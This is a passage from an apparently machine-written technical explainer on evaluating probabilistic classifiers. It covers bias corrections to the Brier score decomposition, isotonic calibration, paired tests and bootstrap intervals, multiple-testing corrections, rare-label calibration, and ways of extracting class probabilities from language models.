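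Each non-empty bin adds the same amount whether it has three cases or three hundred, so the inflation grows with the number of bins relative to the total number of cases, N. Since q(1 − q) is at most 0.25, K bins inflate the term by at most K/(4N). Keeping the inflation below 0.001 with ten bins can therefore take up to 2,500 cases.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives only ten different probabilities (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), and the test set has five emails at each. The sum of q(1 − q) over the ten bins is 1.675, so the inflation is 1.675/50 = 0.0335. That is larger than the true calibration term of 0.008 for the classifier that claimed 99% confidence but was right 90% of the time.

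The same noise spreads the observed frequencies apart, which inflates the resolution term. But part of it also moves the sample's base rate, from which the resolution term measures its distances. The variance of the base rate is (1/N²) × Σ nₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = 0.0034, and the resolution term is too high by 0.0335 − 0.0034, or 0.0302 before rounding. The uncertainty term is too low by the same 0.0034. The three errors cancel exactly, so the total is still right on average:

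| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.0825 | 0.2500 | 0.1675 |
| Average with 50 cases | 0.0335 | 0.1127 | 0.2467 | 0.1675 |
| Average with 1,000 cases | 0.0017 | 0.0840 | 0.2498 | 0.1675 |

These figures assume that every bin gets exactly a tenth of the cases. In a random sample of 50, the counts vary, so the base rate varies a little more. The uncertainty term is then too low by 0.0050 and the resolution term too high by 0.0285, while the calibration term is inflated by practically the same amount as before.

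The expected calibration error has the same problem. For the perfect classifier with five emails per bin, it averages 0.145, as if the probabilities were typically off by 14 or 15 percentage points. With 100 emails per bin, it still averages about 0.03. Lane warns that tests for calibration that use such an uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

### The correction by Ferro and Fricker

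Ferro and Fricker showed that the standard formula overestimates the calibration term, underestimates the uncertainty term, and can either overestimate or underestimate the resolution term. It underestimates resolution, for example, if the classifier separates the cases perfectly. The observed frequencies are then exactly 0 and 1, with no noise to spread them apart, so the only remaining error comes from the base rate.

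Their correction estimates the inflation from the sample and subtracts it. The observed oₖ(1 − oₖ) is on average too small an estimate of qₖ(1 − qₖ), by a factor of (nₖ − 1)/nₖ, so it has to be scaled up. With d as the sample's base rate, the two adjustments are

A = (1/N) × Σ nₖ/(nₖ − 1) × oₖ(1 − oₖ)

B = d(1 − d)/(N − 1)

and the corrected terms are

corrected calibration term = calibration term − A

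corrected resolution term = resolution term − A + B

corrected uncertainty term = uncertainty term + B

The adjustments cancel, so the Brier score doesn't change.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same step when grading a model's stated confidence against its true chance of answering a question correctly, which the evaluator can only estimate from k sampled answers. If the true chance is μ, using the estimate makes the expected squared error too high by μ(1 − μ)/k. Subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1), where m is the share of correct answers in the sample, removes the excess on average. Every confidence method is graded against the same sampled answers, so the correction lowers all their scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. However, the correction can reverse the order of two classifiers' calibration terms, because the classifiers sort the emails into different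 bins and A therefore differs between them.

Kolassa's 64 forecasts show what the correction does in a small sample. A is 0.0151 and B is 0.0040, which gives:

| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.0115 | 0.0613 | 0.2490 | 0.1992 |
| Corrected | −0.0036 | 0.0502 | 0.2530 | 0.1992 |
| Corrected, negative term set to 0 | 0 | 0.0538 | 0.2530 | 0.1992 |

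The corrected calibration term can be negative even though it estimates a squared distance. It should average 0 for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so negative values on some test sets must balance positive values on others. The last row follows the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's program *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score*, which sets a negative calibration term to 0 and adds the difference to the resolution term to preserve the total.

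A corrected term of 0 or less doesn't prove that the forecasts are calibrated. Kolassa's forecaster gave a probability of 0 to eight events and two of them happened, which would be impossible if those forecasts were calibrated. So there is some miscalibration, but the sample is too small to measure it.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no formula can make all three terms unbiased, because any random sample may leave a bin with only one case. An estimate based on one outcome can take only two values, say u if the label applies and v if it doesn't, so its average is uq + v(1 − q). The quantity to estimate is q(1 − q), which is a curve, and no choice of u and v makes a straight line match it for every q. The formula for A is also undefined for such a bin, because it divides by nₖ − 1 = 0. The BSC program leaves these bins out of A, so their noise stays in the calibration term. If every email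 has its own bin, A is 0 and the correction has no effect.

The correction also increases the variance of the calibration term. In the example with 50 emails, the term's standard deviation across test sets is 0.016 with the standard formula and 0.018 with the correction. The correction is worthwhile because the typical error, which combines bias and noise, falls from 0.037 to 0.018. But the estimate is still too imprecise to detect the overconfident classifier's calibration term of 0.008.

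*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives formulas for error bars on both the standard and the corrected terms. The formulas use propagation of uncertainty to approximate how much random variation in each bin's counts would change a term, and they worked in tests on artificial data. Suppose an evaluator has 250 emails and a classifier with six possible outputs. The calibration term can be inflated by at most 6 × 0.25/250 = 0.006, but that is close to the whole calibration term of a moderately overconfident classifier, so the evaluator still needs both the correction and the error bars.

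### How much recalibration would really gain

The calibration term also equals the apparent improvement in the score from recalibration, measured on the same outcomes used to recalibrate. Bröcker found in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the standard formula therefore overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score.

In the example with 50 emails, the perfect classifier has an expected score of 0.1675. Replacing its probabilities with the observed frequencies lowers the score on the same emails to 0.134 on average, an apparent gain of 0.0335. No real gain is possible, because the original probabilities were exactly right. If the company then used the new probabilities on other emails, their noise would raise the expected score by the same amount, to 0.201.

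Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, recommend learning the recalibration from separate data. If labels are scarce, they suggest cross-fitting, which divides the cases into several parts and recalibrates each part with frequencies from the others.

Separate data doesn't remove every bias, and what remains depends on the calculation. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado average the squared gaps between the classifier's probabilities and the frequencies learned elsewhere. Those frequencies are still noisy, so the gaps are still too large. *V-ECE* (2026) instead measures how much the recalibrated probabilities improve the score on held-out cases. Its calibration error can then only err downward on average, because a badly fitted recalibration makes the improvement smaller. For the perfect classifier, whose true calibration term is 0, the averages with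 five emails per bin are:

| Method | Average calibration term |
|---|---|
| Standard formula on the same 50 emails | 0.0335 |
| Standard formula with the correction | 0 |
| Squared gaps to frequencies from another 50 emails | 0.0335 |
| Improvement in score on another 50 emails | −0.0335 |

The method in the last row is the most useful for a company deciding whether to recalibrate. If the score improves on held-out emails by more than chance would explain, recalibration helps. If it doesn't, either the classifier is already calibrated or there are too few emails to correct it, and in both cases the company should keep the original probabilities.

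Simpler recalibration methods need less data. Siegert mentions logistic regression as a way to avoid overfitting when there are almost as many different forecasts as cases. It estimates two numbers, whereas ten bins require ten. Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026) had a similar problem with the log score in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods*, where they compared nine ways of weighing a match between rare DNA profiles. Some methods could produce so many different values that the frequencies became unstable, so the researchers merged neighbouring values with the "pool adjacent violators" algorithm.

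### What isotonic binning cures

CORP, the method that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used on the rain forecasts from Niamey, uses the same algorithm for isotonic regression, which keeps the observed frequencies from falling as the predicted probabilities rise. Evaluators don't have to choose the number of bins, so any two with the same data get the same terms. Their 2021 paper, *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, compared CORP with fixed and data-dependent bins in simulations of calibrated forecasts, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. CORP's estimates of the true frequencies had the smallest mean squared error at every sample size tested.

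Their theory also shows how slowly the estimates improve as the number of cases, N, grows. If a classifier has only a few possible outputs, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many cases. If its probabilities are continuous, the mean squared error is proportional to N^(−2/3), so halving the typical error takes eight times as many.

CORP doesn't remove the bias. It finds the frequencies that give the best score on the sample, provided they never decrease as the predicted probability rises, and this is the kind of fitting Bröcker warned about. Its calibration term is positive unless these frequencies match the predictions exactly, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will almost always get a positive term.

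The size of the inflation is easy to calculate in one special case. Suppose that every email has the same true chance q, and that the classifier's probabilities are all different but extremely close to q. The average calibration term from CORP is then

q(1 − q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ N

With q at 0.5 and 50 emails, this is 0.022. Ten bins of five emails would give 0.050, and a single bin 0.005, so CORP does much better than ten bins but worse than one. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar exception in their simulations, where very few bins did slightly better than CORP if the true frequencies hardly varied with the prediction. This may be the case for a classifier that has learned little about a label.

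Prati and Johari recommend isotonic regression for continuous probabilities because, unlike Murphy's formula, it doesn't degenerate when all the probabilities are different. But it can still degenerate in very small samples. In the scikit-learn example with four emails, the two ham emails got the two highest probabilities. The frequencies already rise with the predictions (0, 0, 1, 1), so CORP merges only equal values and the recalibrated forecast is perfect. The calibration term is again the whole score of 0.0375. The same happens whenever a test set has one positive case and the classifier gives it the highest probability, even if the classifier was right to be unsure.

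An evaluator can check how large a term or gap chance alone would produce. Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed doing this for reliability diagrams by simulating outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, and Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted the idea to CORP. Each simulation draws a label for every case using the classifier's own probability, so an email with a probability of 0.7 becomes positive in about 70% of the simulations, and then recalculates the frequencies. After many repetitions, the range that contains 90% of the results for a calibrated classifier is called a consistency band.

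In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the bands to four sets of solar flare forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score | CORP calibration term | Comparison with the 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | Mostly inside |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.014 | Substantial underprediction |
| ASSA | 0.184 | 0.007 | Mostly inside |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.034 | Substantial underprediction |

All four calibration terms are positive, but those of NOAA and ASSA are consistent with perfect calibration. The same simulation can test the calibration term. In the example with 50 emails, the perfect classifier's term averages 0.0335 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so a term of 0.05 would not be a reason to suspect miscalibration.

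The bands assume that the cases are independent. If ten of the 50 test emails come from one customer with an unusual way of writing, the classifier will probably make the same mistake on most of them. The noise is then larger than the simulation suggests, and the evaluator may mistake the effect of one customer's style for poor calibration.

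## How can two classifiers be compared label by label?

The most precise way to compare two classifiers on a label is to score both on the same cases and look at the difference between their squared errors on each case. Both classifiers will probably do badly on a refund request with unusual wording, for example. Subtracting one squared error from the other removes much of the random variation that the two scores share.

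### The paired difference

Take an email that is a refund request with true probability q. One classifier gives it the probability p and the other gives it r. If y is the outcome, the difference in squared error is

D = (r − y)² − (p − y)² = (r − p)(r + p − 2y)

which is positive if the classifier that gave p did better. Since the average of y is q, the mean of D is

(r − p)(r + p − 2q) = (r − q)² − (p − q)²

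The classifier whose probability is closer to q has the lower Brier score on average. If q is 0.7 and the classifiers give 0.6 and 0.8, the mean difference between their scores is 0, so collecting more data won't show that either is better.

The only random part of D is y, which the formula multiplies by −2(r − p). Since y has a variance of q(1 − q),

variance of D = 4(p − r)² × q(1 − q)

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives these formulas for prediction tournaments. The value of q is unknown, but 4q(1 − q) is at most 1, so the standard deviation of the average difference over N questions is at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasters' probabilities. With N = 100 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. But a perfect forecaster's average lead over a rival who is always off by 0.1 is only 0.01.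 MacKay won a university department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Evaluators often want a test with 80% power at the 5% level. Such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of cases is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of D ÷ (mean of D)²

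Suppose q is 0.8 for every case, and one classifier gives 0.8 while the second gives 0.6. The mean of D is 0.2² = 0.04 and its standard deviation is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so N is (2.8 × 0.16/0.04)², or about 125. If the second classifier gives 0.7 instead, the mean falls to 0.01 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.08, so N rises to about 500.

The last column of the table shows how many cases each would need if the evaluator tested the two classifiers on separate samples. The variance is then the sum of the variances of the two scores, (1 − 2p)²q(1 − q) and (1 − 2r)²q(1 − q).

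| Other classifier's probability | Mean difference | Cases needed, same cases for both | Cases needed for each, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 125 | 310 |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 500 | 6,500 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 2,000 | 123,000 |

If the gap between the classifiers is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many cases. Pairing helps more when the classifiers are similar, because chance then affects their scores in similar ways. It can increase the number of cases needed if their probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.5, because an outcome that improves one score then worsens the other. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, a paired test needs about 31 cases, while separate samples need only about 20 each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable, because language models tend to agree on which questions are hard.

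The same formula applies to two classifiers that give the same answers, 90% of them right, where one assigns each answer a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.99. Their mean Brier scores differ by 0.0081, and detecting that difference takes about 350 emails.

In a real test set, q is unknown and differs from case to case, but the evaluator can estimate the standard error of the average from the standard deviation of the N differences. The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) favours confidence intervals over tests of whether two forecasters are equally good. Unlike a test alone, an interval gives the plausible size of the difference.

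### Resampling cases, documents and annotators

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that the average difference follows a bell curve. The evaluator draws N cases at random from the test set, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the average difference in this sample, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The procedure also works for differences between skill scores, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

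The bootstrap can't add information that the test set lacks. If a test set contains no threats, no resample will contain any. On the 1,000 emails with ten legal threats, the threat detector beat the base-rate forecast by 0.0063, with a standard error of 0.0028. Almost all of the variation comes from ten emails, the eight threats it found and its two false alarms, so the interval depends mainly on how often these emails appear in the resamples.

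*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a program that offers both the bootstrap and a permutation test. The permutation test randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large an average difference would arise if the models were interchangeable. This test can never give a significant result with five cases. There are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so even if one classifier wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

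Statistical methods can disagree when the evidence is weak. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ten pairs of systems on the same 94 prediction-market questions. For three pairs, the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in Brier score excluded zero, but paired t-tests gave p-values of about 0.08. None of the differences was significant after correcting for the number of pairs, so they are at most suggestive.

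Like consistency bands, the standard error and the simple bootstrap assume that the cases are independent. If a test set has 50 emails from ten customers, the evaluator should resample customers and keep all the emails of each one together. The corresponding formula adds up the deviations from the average difference within each customer before squaring them:

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over customers of (sum of that customer's deviations)² )

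Miller found that the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases of them. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

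The same reasoning applies when each annotator labelled a separate batch of emails. An annotator's misunderstanding of a label affects the whole batch, so the evaluator should resample annotators. With three annotators, there are only three independent units, so any confidence interval will be unreliable. When a comparison averages over labels, the unit to resample is the document, because one strange document can distort the probabilities of all the labels at once.

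### Testing dozens of labels

Suppose two classifiers are equally good on all 50 labels. Testing each label at the 5% level will produce 2.5 "significant" differences on average, and if the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one. A table that highlights the winner for each label will therefore probably highlight some differences that are due to chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 labels, a p-value must be below 0.001 to be significant. This more than doubles the number of cases needed, from 125 to about 270 in one of the earlier examples and from 500 to about 1,100 in the other.

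Holm's method is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection. With 50 labels, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported rather than the chance of any false finding. It suits an evaluator who wants a shortlist of labels to examine further.

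The correction has to cover every comparison, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalysed the accuracy of nine language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

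### How often a score picks the better forecast of a rare event

In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated how often the Brier score and the log score identify the better of two forecasts when the event is rare. They imagined 10,000 cells, each covering a place, a period and a range of magnitudes. One forecast gives every cell a 0.001 chance of an earthquake, and the other gives a third of that. They assumed that one of the two forecasts was exactly right, and preferred one only if the 95% interval for the score difference excluded zero.

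| True probability | Score | Prefers the right forecast | No preference | Prefers the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Brier | 21% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Log | 30% | 70% | 0.05% |
| 0.00033 | Brier | 15% | 85% | about 0% |
| 0.00033 | Log | 15% | 85% | about 0% |

Usually neither forecast wins, even though one is three times as high as the other. The forecasts imply 10 and 3.3 earthquakes. With the Brier score, the higher forecast wins only if there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower one only if there are fewer than two. The log score does better when the higher forecast is right, because it more heavily penalises forecasts that are too close to 0.

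An evaluator who ignored the interval and chose the forecast with the lower Brier score would pick the higher forecast whenever there were at least seven earthquakes. The evaluator would choose correctly 87% of the time if the higher forecast was correct and 95% of the time if the lower one was. Using the interval therefore prevents most wrong choices, but also most right ones. To detect the difference with 80% power when the true probability is 0.001, the evaluator would need about 70,000 cells, which would contain about 70 earthquakes.

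Serafini and colleagues also tested the usual interval based on a bell curve. They treated an existing five-year forecast for 8,993 cells in Italy as the truth and simulated 10,000 outcomes from it. For the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow or too wide depending on how different the two forecasts were, because the score differences clustered around two values. They advise against this interval for the Brier score but consider it acceptable for the log score, where the 95% interval contained the true difference in at least 88% of the simulations.

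They treat "no preference" as a useful result because it indicates that the forecasts perform similarly or that there is too little data to tell them apart. They also recommend checking before the experiment whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. An evaluator can do the same for a text label by putting its base rate and a plausible gap between the classifiers into the formula for N.

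### What to do with a small label

If the calculation shows that a label has too few cases, the evaluator can group it with similar labels, average their skill scores, and bootstrap over documents. Twenty labels with five positives each have 100 positives together. However, the average hides differences within the group. If one classifier is better on ten labels and worse on the other ten, the two may look equal. A company that cares only about legal threats learns little from an average that includes 19 other labels.

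Shrinkage keeps a separate estimate for each label but pulls it towards the average of all labels, and pulls noisy estimates more strongly. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) uses this method to estimate the strength of video-game teams, some of which have played few games. For labels, the weight on a label's own result is

weight = V ÷ (V + s²)

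where V is the variance of the true differences between labels and s is the standard error for this label. Suppose that one classifier's skill score is 0.05 higher on average, and that the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so V is 0.01. Two labels both show a difference of 0.30. If the standard error is 0.05 for the common label and 0.25 for the rare one, the weights are 0.80 and 0.14, and the shrunken differences are 0.25 and 0.08. These estimates are more accurate on average, but a rare label on which one classifier really is much better will look ordinary. Estimating V also takes a fair number of labels.

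The evaluator can address the lack of data by collecting more positives, say 200 legal threats, and then combining the stratified Brier scores for threats and other emails, weighted by the real base rate. With ten threats among 1,000 emails, the detector's Brier score of 0.0036 had a standard error of 0.0017. With 200 threats, the same 990 other emails and a known base rate of 1%, the standard error would be about 0.0009. More threats wouldn't reduce it much further, because the remaining noise comes from the two false alarms among the other emails.

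With this method, finding 200 threats by random sampling means reading about 20,000 emails. A keyword search would be faster but would miss threats with unusual wording, which are probably the hardest to classify. The evaluator also has to know the real base rate, because an error in it changes the score and can reverse the ranking if one classifier is better on threats and the other on ordinary emails.

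The easiest option is to report the number of positives and the interval without ranking the classifiers. The company then has to choose on other grounds, such as price or performance on similar labels. Not ranking them is usually the right choice for a label with five positives.

### Henning and colleagues on rare labels

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the calibration of individual labels when each text can have several. Its measure is a form of ECE, so it isn't a proper score, but calculating it required solving the problem of small labels.

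They first reject the common practice of putting the probabilities for all labels into the same bins, because one label's overconfidence can then cancel another's underconfidence. But the usual bins also work badly when each label is binned separately. Suppose a classifier gives a rare label a probability of 0.9 for seven of 2,315 news stories and nearly 0 for the rest, but only four of the seven have the label. Its positive answers are then badly overconfident, with a probability 0.33 higher than the label's actual frequency among them.

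Equal-width bins put these seven stories in a separate bin. If the ECE weights bins by size, as usual, the gap contributes only 0.33 × 7/2,315, or 0.001. If it weights bins equally, bins with hardly any cases count as much as the largest ones. In one of the experiments, 73% of the non-empty equal-width bins held ten stories or fewer. If ten bins instead hold equal numbers of stories, about 231 each, the seven share a bin with more than 200 stories that have probabilities near 0. The average gap in this bin is 0.01, and the ECE is again 0.001. Henning and colleagues found that rarer labels looked better calibrated with equal-count bins.

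Their alternative separates probabilities of at least 0.5 from those below it and creates equal-count bins on each side. By default there are five bins per side with at least five cases each, and fewer if there aren't enough cases. With fewer than ten cases on one side, each side gets a single bin. The error for a label is the plain average of the gaps over its bins, and the final measure, ECE_ML, is the plain average over labels:

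ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ over labels (1/M) Σ over bins |observed frequency − average probability|

where C is the number of labels and M the number of bins for each. The example would get one bin per side, with gaps of 0.33 and about 0, and an error of 0.16. This reflects the unreliable positive answers much better than 0.001. But the measure remains noisy for small labels. If the classifier's probabilities of 0.9 were exactly right, chance alone would still give this label an average error of about 0.05.

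Henning and colleagues tested the measure on two datasets. RCV1 has about 800,000 news stories and 103 topics, with about three topics per story. MIMIC-III has about 53,000 hospital notes and 8,930 medical codes, with about 16 codes per note. They called a label frequent if it had at least 1,000 positives in the training data, medium if it had 100 to 999, and rare if it had fewer than 100.

The table compares several ways of training BERT, a small language model that doesn't generate text, on RCV1. The results are for the 781,261 test stories. The errors are in percentage points, and F1 is the average over labels.

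| Training method | F1 | Error, all labels | Frequent (17 labels) | Medium (50) | Rare (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Repeating examples of rare labels | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Extra weight on positives, more for rarer labels | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Repeating or reweighting the positives worsened calibration, most of all for rare labels. This matches what Carriero and colleagues found in simulations of medical prediction. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets confidently right, improved both F1 and calibration. The rare labels had about 1,600 positives each in the test set, so noise from small bins probably explains little of these differences.

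MIMIC-III is a harder test of the measure, because 7,909 of its 8,930 codes are rare and have only 1.2 positives each on average in the test set. BiomedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, had an error of 3.6 with focal loss, while PLM-ICD, a model built for medical coding, had 5.6. But PLM-ICD was better calibrated on frequent codes (8.3 against 11.7) and medium ones (13.8 against 14.9), and its F1 was almost twice as high. BiomedBERT had the lower overall average because its error on rare codes was 2.2, against 4.6. A classifier that almost never predicts a rare code gets an error near 0 on it, so a plain average over labels still favors classifiers that ignore rare labels, and the results by frequency are more informative.

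Henning and colleagues also asked two LLMs, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion), to list the topics of RCV1 stories, with or without up to 30 similar stories from the training data as examples. They took the confidence in each topic either from the token probability or from a number the model wrote when asked. They used 5,000 stories because running the full test set would have taken more than nine months. To build this sample, they repeatedly picked a random story about the most underrepresented topic. This kept the rare topics in the test but raised the average number of topics per story from 3.24 to 3.55. The table gives the token-probability results for the LLMs.

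| Classifier | F1 | Error, all labels | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 66.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| BERT, focal loss | 67.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3, no examples | 42.8 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3, with examples | 62.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, no examples | 39.0 | 24.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5, with examples | 62.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 10.8 |

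Without examples, the LLMs were far worse on every measure. With examples, their F1 was still four or five points lower than BERT's, but their calibration was close to that of BERT with ordinary training, and slightly better on frequent and medium labels. Henning and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are the better choice given enough training data. Fine-tuned models are also much faster. HiDEC, which is designed for topic hierarchies, processed the 5,000 stories in 15 seconds after about two and a half hours of training, while Llama with examples took almost 41 hours. Both LLMs date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

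The large gap between LLMs with and without examples can't be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain because the rare labels had only about 11 positives each in the 5,000 stories. Henning and colleagues ran each LLM once and each fine-tuned model five times, and their standard deviations measure variation between training runs, not between samples of stories. Since all the classifiers labelled the same stories, a bootstrap over stories could show whether the gap on rare labels between BERT with focal loss (8.1) and Llama with examples (9.8) is larger than chance would produce.

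## Where do a language model's class probabilities come from?

Henning and colleagues read an LLM's confidence from its token probabilities or asked the model to state it as a number. Evaluators can also ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears, or ask the model in a second query whether its answer is true. The choice of method can change a model's Brier score even when its labels stay the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated written confidence, or the reverse.

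An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The four methods differ in whether the evaluator needs to see these numbers:

| Method | What the evaluator uses | Needs token probabilities? | Queries per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each label's name | Yes | 1, or 1 per label for longer names |
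| Verbalised confidence | A number in the answer | No | 1 |
| Repeated samples | Share of k answers that name the label | No | k |
| Second query | Probability that the first answer is true | Yes, unless the model writes a number | 2 |

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine LLMs on yes-or-no questions and could read the token probabilities of only two. Decision models return a probability for each label, so their users don't have to choose how to obtain one.

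### Token probabilities of the label names

Suppose a prompt asks an LLM to label an email "refund", "complaint" or "other". The model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.48 to "refund", 0.12 to "complaint" and 0.04 to "other". The remaining 0.36 goes to tokens that aren't labels, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum, 0.64, gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, which add up to 1.

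Some names have several tokens. For "refund request", the evaluator multiplies the probability of "refund" by the probability that "request" follows it. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, write the general formula as

probability of label k = P(name of label k) ÷ Σ over all labels j of P(name of label j)

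This assumes that exactly one label applies. If an email can have several labels, the evaluator should ask the model a yes-or-no question about each one and renormalise over "yes" and "no".

They tried this on a small LLM, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The table gives its skill scores for the error rate, the Brier score and the log score, each relative to the best forecast that ignores the text:

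| Dataset | Labels | Skill, error rate | Skill, Brier score | Skill, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia articles) | 14 | 0.42 | 0.23 | −1.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 20 | 0.39 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions) | 77 | 0.12 | −0.37 | −1.24 |

The model chose labels better than a program that always picks the most common one, but its probabilities were poor. It scored worse than the base-rate forecast on the log score every time. Its Brier scores were less poor because the Brier score limits the penalty for a confident error. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also scored worse than the base-rate forecast on the log score for three of these four datasets. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

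The most common fault in these probabilities is overconfidence. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that when an LLM gives its answers probabilities above 0.9, substantially fewer than 90% of those answers may be right. Sun and colleagues could read the token probabilities of two models, which gave between 65% and 94% of their answers a probability above 0.99.

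### The letters and the prompt also matter

Evaluators often use letters as answers, so that each answer is a single token. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs whether statements were true, with A for "true" and B for "false", and then swapped the letters. The swap changed the probability of the same answer by up to 23 percentage points on average.

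An evaluator can ask both ways and average the two probabilities, a and b. For any outcome y,

average of (a − y)² and (b − y)² = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + ((a − b)/2)²

so the averaged probability scores better than the two do on average, by a quarter of the squared gap. The last column below applies this to the average shifts. The real gains would be at least as large, because the average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap.

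| Model | Average shift after swapping A and B | Minimum gain in Brier score from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 points | 0.0135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points | 0.0097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 points | 0.0008 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 points | 0.0004 |

For Mistral, the gain is larger than the 0.008 calibration term of the refund classifier that gave 99% probabilities and was right 90% of the time. Plaud and colleagues instead assign the letters at random for each question. This needs only one query per question and keeps a preference for "A" from favouring one answer across the dataset, but the preference still distorts each individual probability.

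The rest of the prompt also affects the probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five LLMs to four sets of questions fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between these prompts changed whether token probabilities or verbalised confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

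These were open questions, which allow many wordings of an answer. Renormalising over a fixed list of labels would probably remove part of the effect, but perhaps not all, because the prompt also changed how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. An evaluator should therefore test a classifier with the exact prompt the company will use.

### Verbalised confidence

A model that answers "no, 95% sure" has given its confidence in "no". The Brier score needs the probability of "yes", so the evaluator has to convert it:

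probability of "yes" = c if the answer is "yes", and 1 − c if the answer is "no"

where c is the stated confidence. The example becomes 0.05. An evaluator who forgets this step would charge the model 0.9025 for a correct "no" instead of 0.0025. Sun and colleagues argue that this confusion explains part of the bad reputation of LLMs' stated confidence.

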